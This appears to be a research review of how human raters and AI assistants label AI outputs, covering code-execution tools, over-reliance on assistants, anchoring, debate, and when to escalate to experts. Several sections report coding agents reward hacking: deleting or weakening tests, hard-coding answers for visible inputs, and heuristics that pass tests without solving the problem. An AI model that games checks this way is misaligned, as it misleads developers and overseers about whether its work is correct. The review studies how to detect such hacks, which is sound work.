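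Results on mathematics were mixed. On one set of problems, the annotators with tools chose the correct answer only about 56% of the time, and ArenaHard without tools beat all of them. On another set, the version with tools beat ArenaHard. Tools also lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points on easy programming problems, where the stronger annotators had already scored above 97%. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the execution step added noise. It may be best to save such tools for answers that raters find difficult.

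We can't infer much from these results about how much the tools would help people. Human annotators also judged the factual pairs, but without the tools. They called 18% of pairs a tie and chose the better answer in about 77% of the rest, somewhat less often than the best AI annotators with tools. The system also passed on only the code interpreter's final conclusion, so the final judge had no output to check it against. Human raters should see the input and output themselves.

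Zhuo and colleagues tested 15 AI judges on the human votes from their website, with and without execution results such as logs and screenshots. With the results, 13 judges matched the votes more often, by about 2 to 9 percentage points. The other two, both versions of the open model InternVL3, did much worse, and the larger one fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The voters had also seen the programs run, so some of the gain may reflect judges and voters having the same information, and it doesn't show that the votes were more accurate.

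### A reviewer that can run the code

Some bugs don't show up in the changed code alone. Suppose a model renames a database field in one file, but another file still uses the old name. The change looks fine by itself, and the program fails only when the second file runs.

OpenAI's code reviewer can read all of a project's files and run code. Trębacz and colleagues compared this setup with one in which GPT-5 saw only the changed lines. With those lines alone, GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With file access and code execution, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Special training improved the reviews further. The researchers added file access and execution together, so we don't know how much each contributed.

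They still gave up some coverage so that a larger share of the comments would be correct. They argue that people bypass a slow or noisy safeguard, even if it is technically good. They also argue that a true comment can do more harm than good, such as one about a typo in someone's personal research notebook. Users can change this balance by instructing the reviewer to report anything from only critical problems to as many findings as possible.

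Programmers seem to use the tool, according to OpenAI's own figures. As of October 2025, it handled more than 100,000 proposed changes a day from outside the company, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. It commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

A review with no comments can still miss bugs, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee. In a test on known bugs, the reviewer found a smaller share of the bugs in Codex's code than in human-written code. A clean review may therefore be weaker evidence that code is correct in relabeling, where a model has written all the code.

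### Which shortcuts running the code exposes

The simplest way to catch a program that memorized the visible tests is to run it on hidden ones. Gabor and colleagues held back about 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. On the 145 unambiguous problems, nine solutions passed every visible test but failed at least one hidden test. Four of the nine were honest attempts that each failed only one hidden test. But three of Claude Code's solutions passed every hidden test with a rule of thumb that didn't solve the problem in general.

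The researchers also checked whether agents had changed the test files. This check is easy to automate, but it flagged some harmless behavior. Gemini deleted the testing script in six cases, but its solution was correct every time, so it may just have been cleaning up.

AI judges that read the code did better on these problems. GPT-4.1 and a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no known errors on the unambiguous ones. But the dataset had only 12 confirmed cases of reward hacking, and there may have been more cases, because people reviewed few of the solutions that no method had flagged.

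Hidden tests also miss shortcuts that don't change the result. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 coding attempts from a small model, using instructions that encouraged shortcuts. Sometimes an agent deleted a failing test but still failed another, so the outcome looked like an honest failure. In 150 other attempts, the program contained a shortcut but passed the hidden tests. Nearly all of these programs added hard-coded answers for the visible inputs to a method that already worked. A rule that flags only programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones would miss both kinds of attempt. Developers who want a model to stop taking shortcuts should penalize these attempts too, because the same shortcuts will sometimes succeed.

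To identify such attempts, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the original and final tests, the finished code and the results of running it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes a similar method for machine-learning tasks. Its AI judges received recomputed scores on public and held-out data, the agent's code and a record of the files the agent had read and written. The scores can reveal an improvement that doesn't carry over to new data, and the record can help explain why. Human raters could use the same kinds of evidence.

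| Shortcut | Evidence that can expose it |
|---|---|
| Deleting or weakening a test | Comparing the test files and running the originals |
| Memorizing the visible answers | Running the program on new inputs |
| Adding memorized answers to a program that already works | Reading the code |
| Using a rule of thumb that suits the tests | Running more varied inputs, or reading the code |
| Raising a time limit instead of speeding up a slow program | Comparing the change with the request |

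The last kind of shortcut is hard for AI models to recognize. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) tested models on 517 simulated coding sessions, about half of which contained reward hacking. The best model, GPT-5.2, scored a macro-F1 of 45% when it judged sessions one at a time and 63% when it could compare several.

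When the models detected a hack, they identified its type fairly well if it involved editing or targeting tests, with scores of 0.6 to 0.95. They scored only 0 to 0.4 on hacks that depended on intent or context, such as misusing a tool or padding the code to look better. The models also tended to label a session honest if the simulated user had accepted the result. People did well on both kinds of hack, which is a good reason to give raters the execution results along with the code and the original request instead of turning the results directly into labels.

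## When do raters follow the assistant into error?

Raters cannot settle every claim by running a test, so they often must decide how far to trust the assistant. Over-reliance means following the assistant when it is wrong, so that the rater does worse than without it. Under-reliance means keeping a wrong label when the assistant has the right one. In the most detailed experiment on this problem, over-reliance was worst when raters saw the assistant's verdict and reasoning, and did not appear when they saw only the evidence the assistant had found.

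### Why an average gain can mislead

Let $q$ be the share of items on which the assistant is right. If $A_{\text{right}}$ is the raters' accuracy on those items and $A_{\text{wrong}}$ their accuracy on the rest, their overall accuracy is

$$A = q\,A_{\text{right}} + (1-q)\,A_{\text{wrong}}$$

In a hypothetical example, unassisted raters label 70% of items correctly and the assistant labels 80% correctly. With its help, raters correctly label 85% of the items it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. Their overall accuracy rises to 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 40% = 76%.

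This assistant raises the raters' average accuracy, but on the items it gets wrong, their accuracy falls from 70% to 40%. If the policy has found an exploit that the assistant always misses, $q$ is zero for that exploit and the assistant's help only makes raters less accurate. The average also hides some under-reliance, because raters still reject the assistant's answer on 15% of the items it gets right.

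Relying too little on good advice can cancel its benefit. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, which can make people too confident when the two agree.

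Suppose a rater and an assistant each start from even odds that a citation is fake, and each arrives at 3 to 1. If their evidence is independent, the combined odds are 9 to 1, but if both are reacting to the same suspicious title, the odds are still 3 to 1. A rater who counts the same evidence twice can therefore be too sure when the assistant agrees, even if they give it too little weight when it disagrees.

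### Evidence, reasoning and verdicts

The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind shows that what raters see matters a lot. Their AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual raters and 80.6% for a majority vote of raters. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the majority vote was right on 71.3% and the fact-checker on 60.5%.

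The researchers then tested the nine versions of assistance on these difficult sentences. One version showed only the fact-checker's web searches and their results, and another added the quotations the fact-checker had selected as evidence. Six others included its reasoning, verdict or confidence score. The last showed two full arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate.

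| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row and the fact-checker's accuracy. (One caption in the paper gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but the statistical appendix gives 67.3%, which also fits the split results.)

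Raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict were 2.5 percentage points more accurate than unassisted raters, a difference within the margin of error. The difference was small because seeing both raised accuracy by about 15 points when the fact-checker was right but lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. At these rates, showing raters the reasoning and verdict lowers overall accuracy if the fact-checker is right less than about 53% of the time.

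A developer who takes the majority vote of several assisted raters could make such errors more common. Suppose five raters judge each sentence independently and all the sentences are equally hard. If each rater is right 61.5% of the time, the majority vote is right 71% of the time. If each is right only 45% of the time, that falls to 41%.

Raters who saw a verdict with a confidence score, but no reasoning, also did worse than unassisted raters when the fact-checker was wrong. All assisted raters had read warnings that the material could be misleading, and the researchers had told them to be critical of it. These warnings may have reduced over-reliance somewhat, but they didn't prevent it.

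Only search results and evidence together helped raters when the fact-checker was right without doing harm when it was wrong. Search results alone made no clear difference in either case. The selected quotations probably saved raters some work while leaving the decision to them. But the experiment does not show that raters can resist misleading quotations, because the fact-checker may have reached its wrong verdicts by misreading the right passages.

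The evidence for the benefit is also weaker than the evidence for the harm. The overall gain from showing search results and quotations had a p-value of 0.023 and was one of nine comparisons with the unassisted group, so luck may have contributed. The loss from showing the reasoning and verdict when the fact-checker was wrong had a p-value below 0.001.

A developer could apply the same idea to critiques, which normally assert that something is wrong. For a suspicious citation, the critic could show the rater the citation and the closest matches from a library search without calling it fabricated. This would be harder for a flaw in reasoning, where the critic's argument is often the only evidence.

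Paying for accuracy did not remove the over-reliance either. Jain and colleagues repeated three of the conditions and offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they labeled at least 80% of sentences correctly. Overall accuracy did not improve significantly. When the fact-checker was wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict still did worse than unassisted raters offered the same bonus.

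### Using raters only where the AI is unsure

Developers can limit over-reliance by asking people to judge only the items on which they tend to be more accurate than the AI. When Jain and colleagues used unassisted majority votes for the 280 uncertain sentences and the fact-checker's verdicts for the rest, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain came from those 280 sentences, 14.6% of the total, on which the raters were 10.8 points more accurate than the fact-checker.

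A later group of raters, given search results and evidence, reached 84.5% accuracy by majority vote on the same 280 sentences, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. However, this group could include people who had taken part before, while the unassisted votes came from the experiment's first wave. When the researchers later tested practiced raters with and without evidence at the same time, the combined systems scored 90.5% and 90.3%. Much of the earlier improvement may therefore have come from practice.

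The method also leaves about half of the errors unreviewed. The fact-checker got about 236 of the 1,918 sentences wrong, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 that went to raters. It was more confident in its other roughly 125 wrong verdicts. Even perfect raters would therefore have raised overall accuracy only to about 93.5%. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they reported results, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

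Some kinds of help also became harmful as raters gained practice. By the third wave, when evidence no longer made a clear difference, unassisted raters were right on 74.1% of the 280 sentences. Showing raters everything, including the verdict and confidence score, lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Because raters had improved, they made fewer errors that the fact-checker could help them fix and more correct judgments that it could lead them to change. A developer who tests an aid on new raters should therefore test it again once they have experience.

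### When agreement comes from the assistant

Raters may stay close to an assistant's suggestion just because they saw it first, an effect called anchoring. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, 410 people labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. The main test used 200 excerpts about health and vaccination, each judged by five people. Some raters saw GPT-4's suggestions as text, with or without a note that they came from AI, while others saw the suggested labels already highlighted.

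Highlighting raised the share of GPT-4's labels that all five people applied from 8% to 38%. The share that at least three of the five applied rose from 40% to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the suggestions appeared. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not noticeably reduce their influence. The suggestions did not save time, but people who saw them felt more confident.

Developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of quality, which makes some sense when the raters are independent. Suppose five people each label 80% of items correctly and make independent errors. All five agree on about a third of the items, and their majority vote is right 94% of the time. If they all instead copy an assistant that is right 80% of the time, they agree on every item, but their majority vote is right only 80% of the time.

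Labels made with an assistant's help also make the assistant look more accurate. When the researchers scored GPT-4's labels against the majority judgments of unassisted people, its average F1 score was 0.47. Against the judgments of people who had seen its suggestions as text, the same labels scored 0.79. The labels in the dataset changed too. Unassisted people labeled four excerpts as mentioning basing vaccination decisions on data, while people who saw the suggestions labeled 19.

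Some of the suggestions may have helped people notice themes they had overlooked, but we cannot tell from the higher score how often that happened. For the same reason, a developer who wants to know whether a critic is accurate needs labels from people who have not seen its critiques.

### Research that strengthens a wrong belief

People given time and sources can still follow an assistant into error. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek out and overweight information that supports what one already believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues asked 106 freelancers to judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two options, and GPT-4 chose the right one 75% of the time.

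Participants first estimated the probability of each option. They revised their estimates after reading GPT-4's answer, then gave final estimates after researching the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4 had written to guide their research.

Participants' final estimates favored the right option 74% of the time without the guidance and 73% with it. Accepting every answer from GPT-4 would have been just as accurate. Participants became more confident in its answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI."

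This reasoning is not always mistaken. Suppose a search finds no contradiction for 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. A person who starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the AI should move to 4.5 to 1 after an unsuccessful search for a contradiction, since 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. For the 40% of wrong answers where the search does find a contradiction, the odds should fall to 0.75 to 1, since 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The average change in the logarithm of the odds, over all wrong answers, should then be

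$$0.6\ln(1.5) + 0.4\ln(0.25) \approx -0.31$$

For a person who knows how often each result occurs, this average can never be positive. In the experiment, the average log odds in favor of wrong answers went up, so participants seem to have given too much weight to agreement with the AI, or too little to signs that it was wrong. Their research was still of some use, since they moved further toward right answers than toward wrong ones. GPT-4 got only 12 questions wrong, so a few unusually misleading ones could have exaggerated the effect.

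The guidance may have failed because it was poor. Specialists judged that only 39% of the suggested research questions on those 12 items were likely to lead a non-expert toward the correct answer. Participants with the guidance did slightly worse than those without it in the first wave, but this difference did not appear in the second.

Every participant recorded an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, and the bias still appeared. Because everyone did this, we can't tell from the experiment whether it reduced the bias. Given the earlier research mentioned above, recording an estimate first remains a plausible remedy for anchoring, but raters who do this may still not search for evidence impartially afterward.

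Deference may also explain some of the earlier success of human-AI teams. In the reanalysis of the sandwiching experiment described above, Recchia and colleagues suggested that participants answered the exam questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. If participants knew 30% of the answers and the model was right on 65% of the rest, this strategy would give 30% + 0.7 × 65% = 75.5% accuracy, about what the team achieved on those questions, without anyone detecting a mistake in the model's reasoning.

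The evidence for this explanation is that participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. This difference does not establish the explanation, because harder questions would also lead to longer conversations. The pattern did not appear on questions about long stories, where participants could not have known the answers in advance. Recchia and colleagues also note that confirmation bias might be weaker with expert judges or better methods than in their experiment.

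### The effort of disagreeing

Raters may accept a suggestion because rejecting it takes more work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them and planted errors in some. Half the participants had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as wrong.

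Participants who had to supply a correction missed more errors but rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was similar to that of the others (68% compared with 66%). This small difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics.

That change matters if relabeling is mainly meant to catch hidden flaws. A developer who asks raters to explain only why they reject a critic's claim may lead them to accept more false alarms. Asking for a short explanation in both cases would make the effort more equal. Beck and colleagues suggest instead that one group decide whether a suggestion is wrong and a different group correct it.

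The experiment also tested whether people become more careful after seeing the AI fail. Half of the participants saw only wrong answers in the first three suggestions, and the others saw only correct ones. This made no clear difference to how well participants judged the next seven. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants did not help either. A few practice items with known AI errors may therefore not be enough to teach raters when to distrust a critic.

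Attitudes toward AI mattered more. People who had expressed more negative views of AI in a survey a week earlier caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. But four of the seven suggestions that counted toward the results were wrong, which favored skeptics. With an assistant that is nearly always right, the same skepticism could lower accuracy. The researchers also had survey answers for fewer than half of the participants and could not assign attitudes at random.

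The type of error had the largest effect on whether participants caught it. They caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. All participants saw suggestions, so we don't know how many of these errors they would have caught without the suggestions. Still, the errors involving reporting rules are the most similar to the subtle errors that relabeling is meant to catch. A rater who doesn't understand the rule has little reason to question the assistant.

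### When the assistant is too harsh

People may be especially willing to accept an AI's mistake when it makes an answer look worse than it is, as a critic's false alarm does. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's work with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The work deserved either an 8 or a 2, and a checklist showed which of its five parts were correct. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the grade came from either a colleague or an AI, then asked what grade the teacher would give.

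When the suggested grade was too low, teachers' grades differed from the fair grade by an average of 1.38 points if they thought the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between teachers, the researchers estimated that the AI label increased the error by 22%. When the suggested grade was too high, the label made no significant difference.

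Many teachers therefore made large errors even when they thought the grade came from a person. The AI label added a smaller effect, and only in one direction. Goulas and colleagues attribute much of that effect to teachers' beliefs about the AI's competence. This explanation is uncertain, because they asked about those beliefs after the grading, and teachers generally rated the AI's ability below a colleague's.

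Each teacher graded only one piece of work, and the checklist made the fair grade unusually easy to find. The study also had no group without a suggested grade, so we cannot tell how much the suggestion contributed to the errors. But the result is a reason to count false alarms separately when testing a critic. If raters defer more readily to unfair criticism than to unfair praise, a critic that only looks for flaws could make them too strict.

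### Hearing both sides

A developer could counter a one-sided critique by showing a defense of the answer next to it. In the Google DeepMind experiment, raters who saw arguments for both verdicts did not over-rely on the fact-checker, but they were no more accurate than unassisted raters (64.9% compared with 67.3%, a difference within the margin of error). The arguments contained about twice as much text as any other form of help, and the researchers suspect that some raters ignored them. The researchers also had not trained the fact-checker to argue for both sides.

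Recchia and colleagues tested opposing arguments in their 192-person experiment, described above. People who only talked to the model answered 69% of the questions correctly, and those who also saw its arguments for both options answered 73% correctly. The model alone scored 75%, so the opposing arguments at best helped people catch up to the accuracy they would have had by always accepting its answers.

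*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reports a clearer benefit. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. By design, about half of them began with a false general belief about the topic. Each copy defended one statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

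Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In another group, participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half of the time. Even though they could ask questions, their accuracy did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The 16-point rise makes these results look more decisive than they are. The debate group started below 50%, so even guessing again at random would be expected to raise its score. The reported percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after. For a group that size, the 95% confidence interval for the final accuracy runs from roughly 47% to 68%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. The difference between the final scores of the debate and single-adviser groups could also be due to chance.

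How often a single adviser is right helps explain why the studies differ. Raters who see arguments for both sides can't tell which answer the AI would have chosen, which is useful to know if the AI is usually right. Raters who reach 58% accuracy after a debate would do better to believe a single adviser if it is right more than 58% of the time. Carro and colleagues made the adviser argue for the wrong answer in half of the cases, so raters who always deferred to it would do no better than guessing. Opposing arguments are therefore most promising for the kinds of flaws that the critic often misjudges, even if its critiques are reliable elsewhere.

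Group discussion did not add to the benefit of a debate. In a separate condition, people discussed the question in small groups after reading the debate, and their accuracy barely changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. When Carro and colleagues instead took a majority vote of the judgments made before any discussion, 62.5% of the group decisions were correct, compared with 43.1% before the debate. Giving more weight to confident judges raised this to 65.3%. A developer who wants several opinions on a disputed answer can therefore collect them separately.

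## When is an expert needed, and what do experts miss?

Even with a critique, a computer and several independent opinions, raters may not know enough to judge an answer. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem about a projectile that explodes in flight. In all four attempts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol used the center of mass to reason about where the fragments land. The center of mass stays on the original path while every fragment is in the air. But the fragments can land at different times, and then their landing points aren't their positions at a single moment, so the argument needs a further assumption.

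A rater who looked up the rule would find it in any mechanics textbook and might well approve the answer. A physicist could notice the gap without help. If a critic had pointed out the different landing times, the physicist could also tell whether the objection mattered.

With the invented values in the simple model above, assisted raters notice 56.5% of flaws. A specialist who accepts every true claim from the critic, but finds no more flaws unaided than a rater, would notice 63.5%. A specialist who finds 60% of flaws unaided instead of 30%, but judges claims no better than a rater, would notice 73%. If the critic misses everything that people miss, judging its claims better adds nothing, but doubling the unaided rate still doubles detection, from 28.5% to 57%.

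Experts are too scarce to judge every answer, so the developer needs triggers, or rules for deciding which answers to send them.

### What each trigger leaves behind

| Trigger | What the expert receives | Errors it never sends up |
|---|---|---|
| Raters disagree | Answers with conflicting labels | Errors that every rater makes |
| Low confidence | Answers about which the rater or an AI reports doubt | Confident errors |
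| A critique the rater cannot check | Claims the rater can neither confirm nor dismiss | Flaws the critic missed, and false claims that the rater wrongly thinks they have confirmed |
| Unusually high reward | Answers the reward model scores far above the rest | Exploits that lift a bad answer only to an ordinary score, and sound answers with scores that are too low |
| Random choice | Any answer, with equal probability | None by design, but a small sample often contains no example of a rare error |

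For *OSReward* (2026), a test set for reward models that judge AI agents operating computers, three graduate students independently judged each recording of an agent at work and wrote down their reasons. When they disagreed, experienced researchers made the decision, and the written reasons showed them the specific points in dispute. The labeling, the expert decisions and a second check of the hardest items took about 800 hours in all.

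How well this trigger works depends on how many raters notice the flaw. Suppose three raters judge a flawed answer independently, and each notices the flaw and rejects the answer with probability $s$. The chance that they disagree is

$$1 - s^3 - (1-s)^3 = 3s(1-s)$$

If $s$ is 0.3, the raters disagree 63% of the time, so the expert sees most of these answers. If $s$ is 0.05, they disagree 14% of the time. If no rater can see the flaw, $s$ is zero and the chance of disagreement is also zero, however many raters the developer adds. Raters who see nothing wrong also have no particular reason to report doubt. An exploit that all raters confidently approve therefore sets off neither of the first two triggers in the table.

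The AI's own confidence may not help either. In the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, sending the least certain sentences to raters raised overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried this on a much wider mix of questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a follow-up that Jain led. The questions included science, long stories and conversations in which someone might be deceiving someone else. GPT-5-mini alone answered 68.9% correctly, and the best rule for choosing between its answers and people's reached 69.3%. On a test set of 952 questions, that is about four more correct answers, which could easily be luck.

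People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached about 78% accuracy. The rules that Xu and colleagues tested achieved about a twentieth of the possible gain. On the deception questions, the AI's confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, but people could still contribute. In one set of these questions, they were better at recognizing social manipulation, while the AI was better at recognizing technical threats. All the participants were lay people, and experts might have been right on more of the questions the AI got wrong.

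Unusually high reward seems the most promising trigger for catching exploits, since training pushes the policy toward whatever earns a high score. But it works only while the exploit is rare. In Hahm and colleagues' experiment, nearly every answer contained the favored word by the fifth round, so a high score would no longer have distinguished those answers. Comparing each score with those of earlier answers to the same prompt would help, though an expert would still have to work out whether the new answers were better or only scored higher.

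Calling an expert is sensible when a rater cannot check a critique, but the developer should ask raters how they checked a claim. A rater who only looked up the center-of-mass rule might sincerely report that they had confirmed the projectile answer.

### How to spend 300 reviews

Suppose a developer has 10,000 new labels and can pay for 300 expert reviews (the numbers are invented). An exploit appears in 1% of the answers, and experts always recognize it but ordinary raters always approve it. The batch therefore contains 100 wrong labels from this exploit.

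A random sample of 300 answers contains three cases of the exploit on average, and there is about a 5% chance that it contains none. A trigger can find many more. If its precision, the share of flagged answers that contain the exploit, is 10%, the same 300 reviews uncover 30 cases. But a trigger based on rater disagreement finds none if the raters all approve the exploit.

| How the developer spends the reviews | Average cases found if precision is 10% | Average cases found if the trigger misses the exploit | Chance of finding at least one case if the trigger misses it |
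|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random | 3 | 3 | 95% |
| 300 flagged | 30 | 0 | 0% |
| 200 flagged, 100 random | 21 | 1 | 63% |
| 100 flagged, 200 random | 12 | 2 | 87% |

A developer doesn't know in advance which exploits a trigger will miss, so some of the budget should go to a random audit. The mixed plans in the table catch fewer of the cases that the trigger would have found, but they have a good chance of discovering an exploit that it can't find. Answers that raters disagree on will reach an expert anyway, so the audit can focus on those that every rater approved.

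Correcting these labels one by one would not remove the exploit. Suppose each of the 100 wrong labels came from a comparison with a sound answer. After experts correct 30 of them, 70% of the labels still favor the exploit, and a reward model fitted to them scores it 0.85 higher than the sound answer. To reverse the preference with 300 reviews, experts would have to correct more than 50 labels, which requires a precision above about 17%.

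The developer could instead count each expert label three times, so that 90 votes for the sound answers outweigh the 70 remaining votes for the exploit. But if a random audit had found only three cases, each expert label would have to count more than 32 times, and so would any expert mistake. It is better to use the audit to learn what the exploit looks like. Once an expert has found three invented citations, for example, the developer can look up every citation in the batch and relabel the answers that fail this check.

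A random audit also lets the developer estimate how common an exploit is, which isn't possible from flagged answers alone. If experts find three cases in 300 audited answers, the rate is between about 0.2% and 2.9%, with 95% confidence. If they find none, the rate is probably below 1%.

Both estimates assume that experts always recognize the exploit. If they recognize only a third of cases, they will find one on average and none about 37% of the time. An audit that finds none would then rule out only rates above about 3%.

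### How expert labels differ from ordinary ones

Experts and ordinary raters can disagree a great deal even when their summary results match. *Whose Gold?* (2026) analyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which crowdworkers and screened experts judged the same pairs of answers. The two groups often disagreed about individual pairs, yet their labels ranked the AI models in the same order. The ranking is all a leaderboard needs, but a reward model learns from the individual pairs. A developer who compared only the rankings might wrongly conclude that experts added nothing.

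Three AI judges also agreed with the crowdworker majority 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points more often than with the expert majority. A developer who sends answers to experts when an AI judge disagrees with the raters may therefore miss some of the pairs on which an expert would have disagreed with both. These comparisons show that replacing crowdworkers' labels with experts' labels would change what the reward model learns, but they don't show that the experts were right.

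The largest measured gain from a second tier of reviewers comes from video captioning. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026), an AI model drafted detailed captions and trained people critiqued them. The AI then revised each caption to fit the critique, and a reviewer checked both. About 20 people wrote critiques, and roughly eight of the best became reviewers.

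The researchers then trained a reward model to tell the revised captions from the drafts. It chose correctly 73.1% of the time when trained on data from before the reviewers' check, and 89.8% when trained on the checked data. With critiques written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy was 62.0%.

Some of the 16.7-point gain may have come from how the researchers measured it. The test captions had passed the same review, so the model trained on reviewed data had learned from material more like the test. The gain is also surprisingly large given that, according to Cen and colleagues, 95% of captions were accurate after one round of critique and revision. The reviewers checked everything, so the study didn't measure what a developer would gain by sending them only a selected share.

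The study also does not compare experts with ordinary raters. The researchers chose their staff from more than 600 applicants, most of them with a background in video production. Recruits typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training, which was the project's largest single cost. A developer who wants expert review in a new field may face a similar delay while the policy keeps changing.

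Cen and colleagues also checked the reviewers. They paid a reviewer $15 for a set of ten videos that needed little correction and up to $35 for a set full of errors. Because this gave reviewers an incentive to report errors that weren't there, the researchers let staff appeal against corrections and rechecked reviewers' work at random. Reviewers had to redo any batch with major problems, and were suspended after three such failures. A developer who pays experts to overturn ordinary labels should probably use similar checks.

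### What a single specialist misses

The FindTheFlaws datasets provide the clearest evidence against treating one expert's judgment as final. Recchia and colleagues collected AI-written answers to medical exam questions that models tended to get wrong, and had several clinicians establish which answers were wrong and why. A single clinician then reviewed the same answers and identified the error in 34% of the 160 flawed ones, compared with 80% for the best AI model.

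The clinician also did poorly at the easier task of separating sound answers from flawed ones, with an F1 score of 0.55. Approving every answer would have scored 0.44, and the best model scored 0.94. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so current ones would probably do better.

This result may understate the clinician's ability to find errors. The researchers counted an error as found only if the clinician's description matched the main annotator's, so the clinician would have received no credit for finding a different, genuine flaw. The study also had no ordinary raters for comparison, and they would presumably have done worse. Even so, there is a fair chance that a single specialist will miss a subtle medical error.

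Using several specialists may help. In a separate test on individual sentences about surgery, three clinicians deciding by majority identified 85% of the errors, slightly more than the best model's 82%. But that test had only 39 flawed sentences, and they may have been easier, so we can't tell whether the panel did better than the single clinician because of its size.

Experts can also approve a correct label that rests on a bad reason. Recchia and colleagues tested skilled programmers on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program but misidentified its flaw. The programmers explained what was wrong with the argument only 26% of the time, compared with 40% for the best model. Experts who review a rater's decision should therefore identify the flaw themselves before they read the rater's explanation.

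### When experts disagree

On some questions, a panel of experts could not agree on an answer key. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5. When researchers judged alone, two of them preferred the same proposal, out of a pair written for the same question, 53% of the time, barely better than chance. If every pair has a right answer and researchers err independently, each was right only about 62% of the time.

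The researchers then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. Agreement with people outside the pair rose to 68% for judgments in which a researcher reported strong confidence, but across all judgments it fell slightly, to 49%. Discussion therefore seems to have helped mainly when the developer could also discard judgments that the expert was unsure about.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. The best AI model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the others were close to chance, so AI could not yet replace the experts on this task.

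The 77% is too high for escalated items, though, because the researchers kept the pairs that at least one expert found easy, while developers send experts the comparisons that ordinary raters found difficult. Agreement on escalated items could be much closer to 53%. Replacing a rater's label with one expert's might then add as much noise as it removes.

Recordings of the discussions show that in 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. An extra expert could settle these disagreements by reading more carefully or knowing more. But 23% came from different expectations about how experiments would turn out, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and practicality should count. An extra expert could not settle these, so the developer should keep the disagreement in the data instead of forcing a single verdict.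 Matching proposals to people who know the narrower topic, as Baig and colleagues recommend, might reduce the disagreements about experimental results.

### When the answer key is wrong

Experts make mistakes even on questions that have a right answer. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), specialists contributed 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A leading expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less without AI help. The researchers initially concluded that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. Each time, the corrected solution matched the model's answer, and Astra finished with 49 of 50 right.

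Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale when they asked physicists to audit popular physics tests. One was the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by specialists. The physicists examined 98 questions on which the official scoring had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol. In 86 of them, the question or the official answer was flawed. In four, the scoring system had rejected a correct answer. The model was wrong on the other eight.

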